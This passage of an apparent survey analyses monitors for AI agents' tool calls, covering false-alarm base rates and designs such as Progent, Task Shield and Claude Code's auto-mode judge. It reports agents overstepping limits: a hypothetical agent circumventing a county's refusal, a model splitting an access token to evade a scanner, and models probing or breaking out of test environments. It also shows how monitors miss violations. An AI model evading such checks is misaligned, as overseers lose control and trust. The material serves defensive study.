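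A scan's target reveals little about its purpose, as the scans that follow the disclosure of a serious flaw show. In late December 2013, a researcher published details of a backdoor in common home routers, which anyone could reach through port 32764. Shodan began scanning that port within 48 hours. Security companies, two academic institutions and rented servers with no identifying information followed. Some of those servers were at hosting companies with a reputation for tolerating abuse. The scanning came from 22 machines, which ran 43 scans that each covered at least 1 percent of the address space. All the scanners except Shodan used ZMap or Masscan. Durumeric and colleagues thought some of the anonymous scanners were probably attackers but could not be certain.

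Companies now do much of this scanning. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scanning tool ZMap sent 35 percent of all Internet-wide TCP scan packets in the first quarter of 2024. (TCP is the protocol that most services use to open a connection.) The paper counts 307 research papers based directly on ZMap data, but none of the 100 networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. Most of the traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, many of which sell information about which systems are exposed to the Internet. At least two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, have also built ZMap into their malware. ZMap puts a fixed number in its packets by default, though some modified versions leave it out. Defenders can often recognise ZMap by this number, but they can't tell from it who is running the program.

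Scan volume has also grown. Griffioen and colleagues recorded 11 million scan packets a day in 2015 and 345 million in 2024, by which time well-known scanning organisations were covering every port on the entire IPv4 Internet. A site owner who treats every scan as the start of an attack will therefore raise many alarms about companies and researchers. The later section on sequences discusses whether a scan predicts an attack at all.

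### Declared identity and lists of known scanners

Since the probes look alike, defenders often try to find out who sent them. Some scanning organisations publish the addresses they use. Others can be recognised through reverse DNS, a lookup that returns the name registered for an address. *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* (2019) uses both methods to remove known scanners from traffic data. Published address ranges identified Censys, Rapid7 and Kudelski, and reverse DNS identified Shodan's machines, whose names ended in "shodan.io". The five most common sources at one Internet provider were Shodan machines in a network also well known for hosting malicious ones, so the network's reputation would have been a poor way to identify them.

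*Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, 2023) sets out a common format for such declarations. The scanning machine runs a small web server with a file called "probing.txt", which gives a contact address, an expiry date and a one-line description of the measurement. Anyone who receives a strange packet can look up the file at the address the packet came from. Alternatively, the sender can put a link to the description inside the packet, although some networks may discard the packet because of the extra data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which scans British systems for vulnerabilities, similarly uses reverse DNS to give the address of an explanatory page.

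Attackers can make the same declarations, describing a hostile scan as research or naming an innocent organisation, which then gets the complaints. Vyncke advises recipients who can't or don't want to confirm a declaration to treat the traffic as if it came without one. A file at the source address is harder to fake than a link in a packet, and the two together are better evidence than either alone. But even a confirmed declaration establishes only who is scanning and what they say their purpose is.

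Public lists save each defender from doing this work separately. In *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners*, Anand, Dainotti and colleagues (2023) used a list of "acknowledged scanners", 36 organisations that make some effort to disclose their intentions. They looked for these among sources that had reached at least 10 percent of the addresses in their telescope. In 2022 the acknowledged scanners made up about 3 percent of such sources but sent 24 percent of the packets, so recognising a few organisations can explain a large part of the traffic. The list was far from complete, however, as reverse DNS found about 7,600 more addresses belonging to organisations of this kind.

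Lists also go out of date. Griffioen and colleagues divided the Internet into blocks of about 65,000 addresses and found that in more than half of them, scanning at least doubled or halved from one week to the next on average. They recommend using blocklists only as live feeds.

A scanner's failure to identify itself is weak evidence that it is hostile. Anand and colleagues call unacknowledged scanners "likely miscreant", which is probably right for many of them, but in 2014 Shodan was a well-known service and still published nothing about the addresses it scanned from. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP Signals* (2025) infers malicious activity from the fact that three of the four heaviest scanners were in hosting networks and had no research context. However, 58 percent of scan sources in hosting networks belonged to one company that sells research scanning.

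Defenders must also decide how to respond to a detected scanner. In one day at the larger laboratory, the sequential test flagged nearly 14,000 sources, most of them probably worms, but the laboratory's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day. For crawlers and proxies, Jung and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence before blocking, or lifting the block automatically after a while. The laboratory also kept a list of important outside machines that it would never block, because an attacker could otherwise forge their addresses to get them blocked.

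Many networks hardly respond to scans. The University of Michigan's scanners sent more traffic than all but two other scanning operations in January 2014, yet networks covering only about 0.05 percent of public IPv4 addresses had blocked them. More than half of the organisations that blocked them did so only after more than a year of daily scans. Some blocks were also much too broad. Of the web servers that the scanners could no longer reach, 39 percent had also become unreachable from an unrelated part of the university's network. This is partly why Durumeric and colleagues recommend publishing the exact range of addresses used for scanning, so that anyone who objects can block the scanners without blocking the rest of the university.

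## Why most alarms are false and where to set the threshold

The sequential test wrongly flagged about 1 percent of benign sources. If hostile activity is rare enough, 1 percent of the harmless activity can far exceed all the hostile activity, and then nearly every alarm is false. People often forget this when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate matters more to intrusion detection than the ability to recognise attacks.

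### The base-rate argument

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right. Write b for the base rate, r for the recall and f for the false positive rate. Correct alarms make up b × r of all actions, and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f. The precision is therefore:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 100 are reconnaissance. A monitor with a recall of 90 percent flags 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless calls. Reconnaissance then accounts for about 0.9 percent of the 10,089 alarms.

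| Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Perfect recall would barely improve the monitor's precision, but a lower false positive rate would improve it a lot. For half of its alarms to be right, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless calls.

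An alarm with a precision of 0.9 percent is still very informative. Before the alarm, the odds that a call was reconnaissance were 1 to 9,999. The alarm multiplies them by r/f, which is 90 here, so they rise to about 1 to 111, and the call is still almost certainly harmless.

In the longer version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, from 2000, Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent would be right. Axelsson compared this requirement with the published results of several detectors. A few came close, but others had false positive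 rates ten to a thousand times too high.

He said he had no measurements of how often intrusions happen. The base rate for agents is also uncertain, and depends on what counts as a violation and which calls the monitor checks. Anthropic's search found four serious break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. In ScopeJudge, whose tasks tempted agents out of scope, 7.7 percent of calls were violations. The judge that was right in half of its alarms on those tasks would be right in only about one in 800 alarms if the base rate were 1 in 10,000 and its error rates stayed the same.

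Alarms are more reliable where violations are more common. If 10 percent of the calls that agents make just after a refusal were violations, 91 percent of the alarms about those calls from the monitor in the first row of the table would be correct. Knowing where violations are likely can therefore help as much as a better detector.

### Errors over a whole run

An agent makes many calls in a run, and each one gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in n harmless calls is:

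1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 1 percent per call, a harmless run of 49 calls has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag. A run of 12 calls, the length of the records-portal example, has an 11 percent chance. To reduce the chance for 49 calls to 1 percent, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.02 percent per call.

The base-rate problem remains when we count runs instead of calls. A million calls make up about 20,400 runs of 49 calls each. If the 100 reconnaissance calls all fall in different runs, the base rate rises from 0.01 percent to 0.5 percent. But the monitor now wrongly flags 39 percent of harmless runs, so only about 1.2 percent of the flagged runs contain reconnaissance.

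In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that treats enumeration as suspicious may flag all of calls 3 to 8 in the records-portal example and nothing in a run that only follows links. The average number of false flags stays the same, but they fall on fewer runs. In the extreme case, 1 percent of harmless runs would have every call flagged and the rest would have none. The same users would be affected every time, so someone who regularly collects from numbered archives might find the agent unusable even though the average error rate looked acceptable.

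### Why harmless activity sets off alarms

False alarms in network security also tend to come in groups with a common cause. A misconfigured server, for example, might set off the same alarm all day. In the early 2000s, one of IBM's service divisions asked the company's researchers for help with detection systems that raised thousands of alarms a day. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch proposed grouping similar alarms so that an analyst could find and fix the cause of each group. In *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis*, Julisch (2003) attributed about 90 percent of alarms to a small number of root causes.

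Much newer data fit this well. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. For the last 20 months or so, which produced 14.4 million alerts, they sorted the alerts by cause:

- 0.01 percent came from attacks that succeeded.
- 27 percent came from attacks that failed.
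- 49 percent were "benign triggers", in which the rule had correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation.
- 24 percent had causes that the researchers could not determine.

The share of correct alerts is therefore 0.01 percent if only successful attacks count, and at least 27 percent if failed attempts count too. An analyst with limited time may care only about successful attacks, but a monitor of AI agents should also count failed attempts, because reconnaissance is a violation whether or not a break-in follows.

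Three causes produced about 94 percent of the benign triggers:

| Cause of the benign trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Tests and audits by outside security companies | 2.69 million |
| Failures in logging | 2.55 million |
| Partner organisations' domain names on the centre's own machines | 1.41 million |
| The centre's own scans for weaknesses | 0.19 million |
| All others | 0.23 million |

Yang and colleagues also found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts for no obvious reason. Some were running web scrapers, and others were legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without telling the security team. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the security team's own members had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

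In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) separate benign triggers from false alarms in the narrow sense, where nothing relevant to security has happened. They interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' systems and investigate alarms. One interviewee had a customer that sold a product called something like a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "DROP TABLE" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team couldn't switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack. In another case, analysts spent time investigating a customer's heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company, which the customer had recently bought.

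The distinction matters for agents because the two problems need different remedies. If a monitor mistakes a request for a restaurant's report for an attack command, parsing the request more carefully will help. If it flags calls 3 to 8 as enumeration, the label is correct, so better detection of enumeration won't remove the alarm. The monitor needs context showing that the county publishes the reports by number and that the user asked for them.

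Detectors that look for unusual behaviour have a related problem, which is that unusual behaviour isn't necessarily malicious, as Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson pointed out in 2010. The first TikTok researcher to guess IDs on a given network would look very unusual, even if the research was legitimate. Rarity can still help to sort alarms after they go off. Yang and colleagues scored each machine by how rare its combination of alert types was, and the machines involved in successful attacks had unusually high scores. But they had the necessary data for only three attacks.

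Fixing the causes of false alarms is usually better than raising the alarm threshold, since it can remove thousands of them without making the detector less sensitive to everything else. NCC Group's *ruling the rules* reports that the detection rules the security company Fox-IT wrote for itself were critical to its system's performance. Still, each exception leaves a gap. If an exception is too broad, the detector could miss an intruder who takes over an exempted scanner, or an agent that is allowed to enumerate one archive but moves on to another.

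### What false alarms do to analysts

False alarms use up time. At the supercomputing centre, automatic blocking dealt with 45 percent of the alerts in the second period. That left almost 13,800 a day for a security team of nine, or about 1,500 each, which is more than anyone can investigate properly.

False alarms also seem to make people trust the system less. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to avoid setting off an alarm at night and to tamper with it during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

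In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate, and the researchers attribute most of those false alarms to benign triggers. Some later work treats the estimate as a measurement. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language model agents for sorting alerts, cites it as a finding of "empirical studies", alongside industry reports of 40 to 45 percent. Both figures are the share of alarms that are false, or 100 percent minus the precision. Neither directly measures the false positive rate as defined here, which could be 1 percent in either case.

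Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had little respect for alarms that came without a usable explanation. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Distrust caused by earlier false alarms is a plausible but unproven explanation. The interviews are limited evidence of how common alarm fatigue is, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and most participants worked in Britain.

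Analysts can struggle to explain why an alarm is false. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees were right in 83 percent of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. A system trained on such verdicts may therefore learn the analysts' habits without the facts that would explain them.

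### Language models that sort alerts

Alerts arrive faster than people can read them, so researchers have started using language models to sort them first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for an agent that does this. Each version started with one alert, searched the surrounding logs, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from an attack that consisted mostly of guessing directory names and scanning a WordPress site.

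All five missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. They tended to treat an empty search as evidence of innocence. When their searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One version corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning context, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts. It passed on 18.4 percent of all alerts, which works out to 230, and 12 of those were harmless. Its false positive rate was therefore about 1.2 percent.

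That is a large improvement, but the test leaves out the harmless activity that is hardest to tell from an attack. Two rules about 400-range error codes produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. A harmless data-gathering agent that guessed report numbers might well have triggered the same rules, but the sample included no such activity. Attack alerts also made up 18 percent of the sample. If they made up 0.01 percent and the error rates measured in the test stayed the same, fewer than 1 percent of the escalated alerts would come from attacks.

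Small tests can't show that a false positive rate is low enough. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 language models on tasks that included 135 alerts, a mixture of real attacks and false alarms. Even if all 135 had been false alarms and a model had dismissed every one, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 2 percent. To show with the same confidence that a monitor's rate is as low as the 0.009 percent in the first example, a tester would need to run it on about 33,000 independent harmless calls without one false alarm. Those calls would also have to resemble the ones the monitor will check in use.

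### When an alarm justifies action

An alarm can be useful even if its precision is low. When few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes a compromise using policies based on waiting times. A more general approach is to compare the harm from acting on a false alarm with the harm from ignoring a real one.

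Let p be the probability that a call is a violation, given everything the monitor knows. C_false is the cost of blocking a harmless call, and C_miss is the cost of letting a violation through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

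If a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a false block, a monitor should block any call with more than a 1/51, or about 2 percent, chance of being a violation. It would then block a call that is 97 percent likely to be harmless. This is reasonable if that ratio is right, but it would annoy a lot of users.

The monitor can often do something less disruptive than blocking, such as asking a person or running a slower, more thorough judge. Suppose a check carries a loss of 0.1 and always gives the right answer. Checking then has a lower expected loss than allowing when p × 50 exceeds 0.1, so when p is above 0.2 percent. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − p exceeds 0.1, so when p is below 90 percent. With these losses, the monitor should allow calls below 0.2 percent, check those between 0.2 and 90 percent, and block the rest.

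In the example of 1,000,000 calls, each alarm has a 0.9 percent chance of being right, enough for a check but not for a block. The total costs show how much this matters:

| Policy | Cost of false blocks or checks | Cost of missed violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Block every flagged call | 9,999 | 500 | 10,499 |
| Check every flagged call | 1,009 | 500 | 1,509 |
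| Check every call | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Blocking on every alarm costs twice as much as having no monitor, even though the monitor catches 90 percent of the reconnaissance. Checking the same alarms cuts the cost by about 70 percent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a check always catches a violation. If the check instead misses 40 percent of violations, about the same share as the best of the five ordinary agents in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, checking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.3 and 4 percent. Above that range, blocking is better because violations are too likely and the check misses too many of them. A tired reviewer who approves nearly everything is an even worse check, so the number of false alarms affects how useful the reviews are. The formula leaves this out because it treats each decision separately.

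It also needs p to be a real probability. If a judge's estimate of 50 percent is based on a test in which violations were common, it will be far too high in ordinary use unless someone corrects for the lower base rate. A yes-or-no answer is easier to handle, because you can put the judge's measured recall and false positive rate into Bayes' rule with a realistic base rate.

How much a miss or a false alarm matters to someone depends on whether they bear the harm. Interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at companies paid to monitor other organisations' networks pass on many doubtful alarms because they are afraid of missing something. The analyst would be blamed for a miss, while the customer deals with the false alarms. A company that runs an agent may have the opposite incentive, since its own users notice every false block, while an outside website bears much of the harm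 from a missed violation. If C_miss leaves out the harm to the website, the threshold will be too high.

The harm from missing a violation also differs from call to call. At the records portal, calls 3 to 8 request reports that the county publishes, so they would do little harm even if the agent's purpose were hostile. With a C_miss of 2, the threshold for blocking them would be 33 percent, and guessing a few report numbers wouldn't bring the probability of a violation close to that. Call 12 requests a draft that the county has just refused to provide. With a C_miss of 50, the threshold is only 2 percent, and the refusal at call 11 is probably enough to reach it. A check might still be worthwhile in case the older address is an official alternative, but the monitor would have to ask the county or someone who knows its rules, because the user can't settle that question.

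## How monitors of agent actions are built

An action monitor has to compare each tool call with some standard, which can be a fixed list of rules, a policy written for the particular task, the user's goal, or a language model's view of what the user authorised. The choice of standard largely determines which mistakes the monitor makes. In the records-portal example, the agent tries an undocumented value in call 9, uses the resulting error message in call 10, and is refused in call 11. In the version of the run used below, it goes around the refusal in call 12.

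### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is an ordinary program that checks each of an agent's calls against a list of allowed hosts and HTTP methods and a limit on requests per minute. The check is fast and takes little compute, and text planted on a web page can't cause the program to allow a call that breaks the rules.

For the county's portal, a reasonable list would allow GET requests to the portal's host at up to one per second. It would allow calls 9 to 11, and also call 12 if the older address is on the same host. Limiting the agent to documented addresses and values would probably block call 12, but it would also block call 9, which is harmless, and any official download the county forgot to document.

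*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed rule sets on an agent that handled files and email. With no rules, the agent completed an average of 14 of 20 tasks. With rules that prohibited only deletion, it completed 12.2 and could still forward emails inappropriately. With rules that prohibited every change, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. The second rule set would be far too lenient at the portal, where none of the agent's calls changes anything.

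Rules are also harder to write for websites than for a known application. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents tools that help developers write such rules, partly by analysing an application's source code. It warns that access control works less well on the web because web environments are more fragmented. Agent operators also seldom have the source code of the sites their agents visit.

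Users often loosen the rules themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before running a command, but users could write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. An agent with that permission could put calls 9 to 12 into a Python script, and the rule would check only that the command began with "python".

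### Policies written for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian propose Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, which argument values are acceptable, and why. An ordinary program then checks every call against the policy and returns blocked calls to the agent with the reason.

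In one example, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy prohibits deletion and allows the agent to send email from the user's account to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent". The policy is easy to enforce, but the agent could put "urgent" in the subject of any email.

With Conseca, the agent completed 12 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the lenient fixed rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. The result is promising, but the test was small and used invented tasks.

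Conseca's model never reads incoming emails or web pages, so planted text can't influence the policy. But it also has to write the policy without knowing what the agent will find. At the portal, it couldn't know that "status" is a valid field or that report 4107 is a draft, so it would probably allow all GET requests to the portal, and calls 9 to 12 would pass. A narrower guess at the permitted addresses might block calls that the task needs.

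*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the policy to change during the run. Each policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid calling a tool with certain arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. After each call, a language model decides, without reading the result, whether the policy might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy, P′, is a narrowing if:

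A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A program called a solver tests this by looking for any call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds none, the new policy takes effect at once. Otherwise the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if planted text has fooled the model that proposes the updates.

This works better at the portal. Suppose the first policy allows searches and requests for reports at the documented address. Calls 9 and 10 pass. The result of call 10 shows that report 4107 is a draft, so the model could remove that report from the policy, which would block call 11. If the model doesn't, call 11 runs and the county refuses it. Call 12 uses an address outside the policy, so it can run only if someone approves an expansion. The solver can show that a policy hasn't grown, but not that the first policy was right. If that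 policy had allowed the portal's whole host, call 12 would need no approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The first policy alone cut it to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a person could feasibly review each expansion. When a person did review them, no attack succeeded.

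In the main tests, however, the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may cause Progent's updates to loosen the policy. The solver would detect the change, but automatic approval would allow it.

The tests also provide little evidence about reconnaissance or overreach. Shi and colleagues assumed an honest user and, on AgentDojo, always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information. Allowing these reads is sensible for an assistant that manages email and bank accounts, but a data-gathering agent and someone mapping a server both do almost nothing except read.

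### Checks that a call serves the task

A monitor can also ask whether a call helps with what the user wants, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, do. Their system uses a language model to list the user's tasks, along with every instruction in the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. For each instruction e and each user task t, the model assigns a score c(e, t) between 0 and 1 for how much e contributes to t. The system adds up the scores:

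C(e) = Σₜ c(e, t)

The check flags an instruction only if its total score across the user's tasks is zero or below a small threshold. Checking which rooms are free gets a high score if the user's task is to book a meeting room. Searching recent files for a budget the user wants to share gets a medium score, because the search is reasonable but may fail. Since no score is negative, adding tasks to the user's list can make the check more lenient but never stricter.

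With GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack that Jia and colleagues tried on AgentDojo from 47.7 to 2.1 percent. The agent also completed 70 percent of its real tasks under attack, up from 50 percent without Task Shield. The check is good at catching calls that have nothing to do with the task. If the agent followed text on the portal and tried to look up the inspectors' home addresses, those calls should score zero.

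Calls 9 to 11 are reasonable attempts to complete the collection and would probably get medium scores. Call 12 might score higher than any of them because it delivers another 2025 report. The check would therefore allow call 12, the only violation among the four.

LlamaFirewall, a free set of guardrails from Meta developed by Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, includes a related check called AlignmentCheck. According to The Hacker News (2025), it inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal. At call 12 the agent is still collecting reports for the user, so a check for hijacking should find nothing wrong. LlamaFirewall also lets users add their own scanners by writing a text pattern or a prompt. A user could add one that checks whether the agent is going around a refusal, but they would have to anticipate that problem.

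### The judge in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a judge to check calls before they run. The judge decides whether the user authorised the action. An action isn't authorised just because it helps with the user's goal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder. Other actions, including web requests and most shell commands, go to the judge. Auto mode suspends any user rule that allows an interpreter such as Python, so interpreter commands go to the judge too.

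The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it looks at the same information again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Its prompt includes more than 20 default rules on what to block, some exceptions, and a description of which systems the user trusts.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so the agent can't argue for its actions. It also removes the tools' results, which may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results, the judge did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A judge that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous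 actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks the first stage's flags before any call is blocked. If one call in 1,000 is a violation and recall is the same as on the overeager cases, about 1 percent of the first stage's flags would be right, compared with about 17 percent after the second stage. However, the two stages together miss more violations than the first stage alone. Even with a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a run of 49 harmless calls has an 18 percent chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

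The 17 percent miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Later tests gave very different results. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the judge, then gave the judge more context about the user's systems, which cut its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12 to 7 percent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81 percent of unauthorised actions and blocked 20 percent of harmless ones. Some of the test's actions never reached the judge because the fixed rules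 allowed them. Among the 160 that should have reached it, auto mode still missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones. The scenarios varied the risk level and how much an action could affect, so they were probably much harder than ordinary work. None of these miss rates should be expected to hold for data collection on the web.

At the portal, all four calls would go to the judge because they are web requests. The judge would probably allow calls 9 to 11. Call 12 would look like a second attempt to fetch the same report from another address. The judge never receives the result of call 11, which contains the refusal that makes call 12 a violation. In a similar case that Anthropic gives as an example of an action to block, an agent got a login error and started searching for other access tokens. The commands themselves show that search, but at the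 portal only the address changes.

One possible remedy is to give the judge only the status code from the result, since a three-digit number can't contain planted instructions. Anthropic has done something similar with code, where the judge now receives the current state of the user's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. However, most of the default rules protect the user's own systems and data, so protecting a county's old, unguarded web address may require a separate rule.

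Agents can also delegate work to other agents, and a judge could mistake the first agent's instructions to the second for the user's wishes. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results come back.

### Monitors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewer agent that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped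 to ask the user after the other three.

The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which Codex was overeager, and 99.3 percent of certain attacks that used planted instructions. It also approved 99.1 percent of the real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9 percent is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve, and the evidence on permission prompts below makes that doubtful. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox.

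Calls 9 to 12 would go to this reviewer under the default settings, because they need the network. Some users avoid such reviews by setting broad rules that allow commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command that began with "python".

OpenAI built a different monitor for a model that works on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether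 to continue.

Of the designs here, this one seems best suited to call 12, because it can connect the refusal with the detour that follows. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, then logged in to other machines belonging to the same user and tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. That is at least overreach by the definition used here, even if it caused no harm. OpenAI gave no error rates for the monitor.

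Anthropic is much stricter in its test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic introduced in August after the break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations. The classifier looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it finds any of these, it blocks the model's call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its training environments, modified to avoid teaching models to evade it.

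Ending the task is reasonable in a sealed test environment, since the staff can repeat the test and the model seldom has a good reason to probe the environment's boundaries. But Anthropic, for example, asks outside evaluators to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, so a monitor there would need to distinguish that stage from the real test. The announcement gave no error rates for the classifier. On the open web, a similar classifier might treat calls 3 to 9 as probing and end a legitimate task before the agent learned of the draft.

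### Classifiers for cyber misuse

Anthropic's generally released models also have classifiers that read their inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking, such as writing malware or offensive exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness). These classifiers can interfere with legitimate security work, because an authorised tester may need to write exploits too. Anthropic gives security evaluators and some early partners versions with reduced safeguards, so that they can measure what the models can do and carry out defensive work. This suggests that the normal classifiers would block too much of that work, though it isn't evidence of how often. The arrangement also has a drawback, because the models in the July incidents were intentionally running without these safeguards.

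False alarms can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness. In one comparison by Jia and colleagues, adding a detector of planted instructions reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69 to 41 percent, even though there was no attack.

A misuse classifier would probably allow all four calls at the portal because none contains malware or an exploit. It could therefore block an authorised penetration test but let the agent take a draft the county had refused to provide.

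### Responding to a flag

The best response to a flagged call depends on the harm it could do and on who can settle the doubt.

| Response | When it might suit the portal run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
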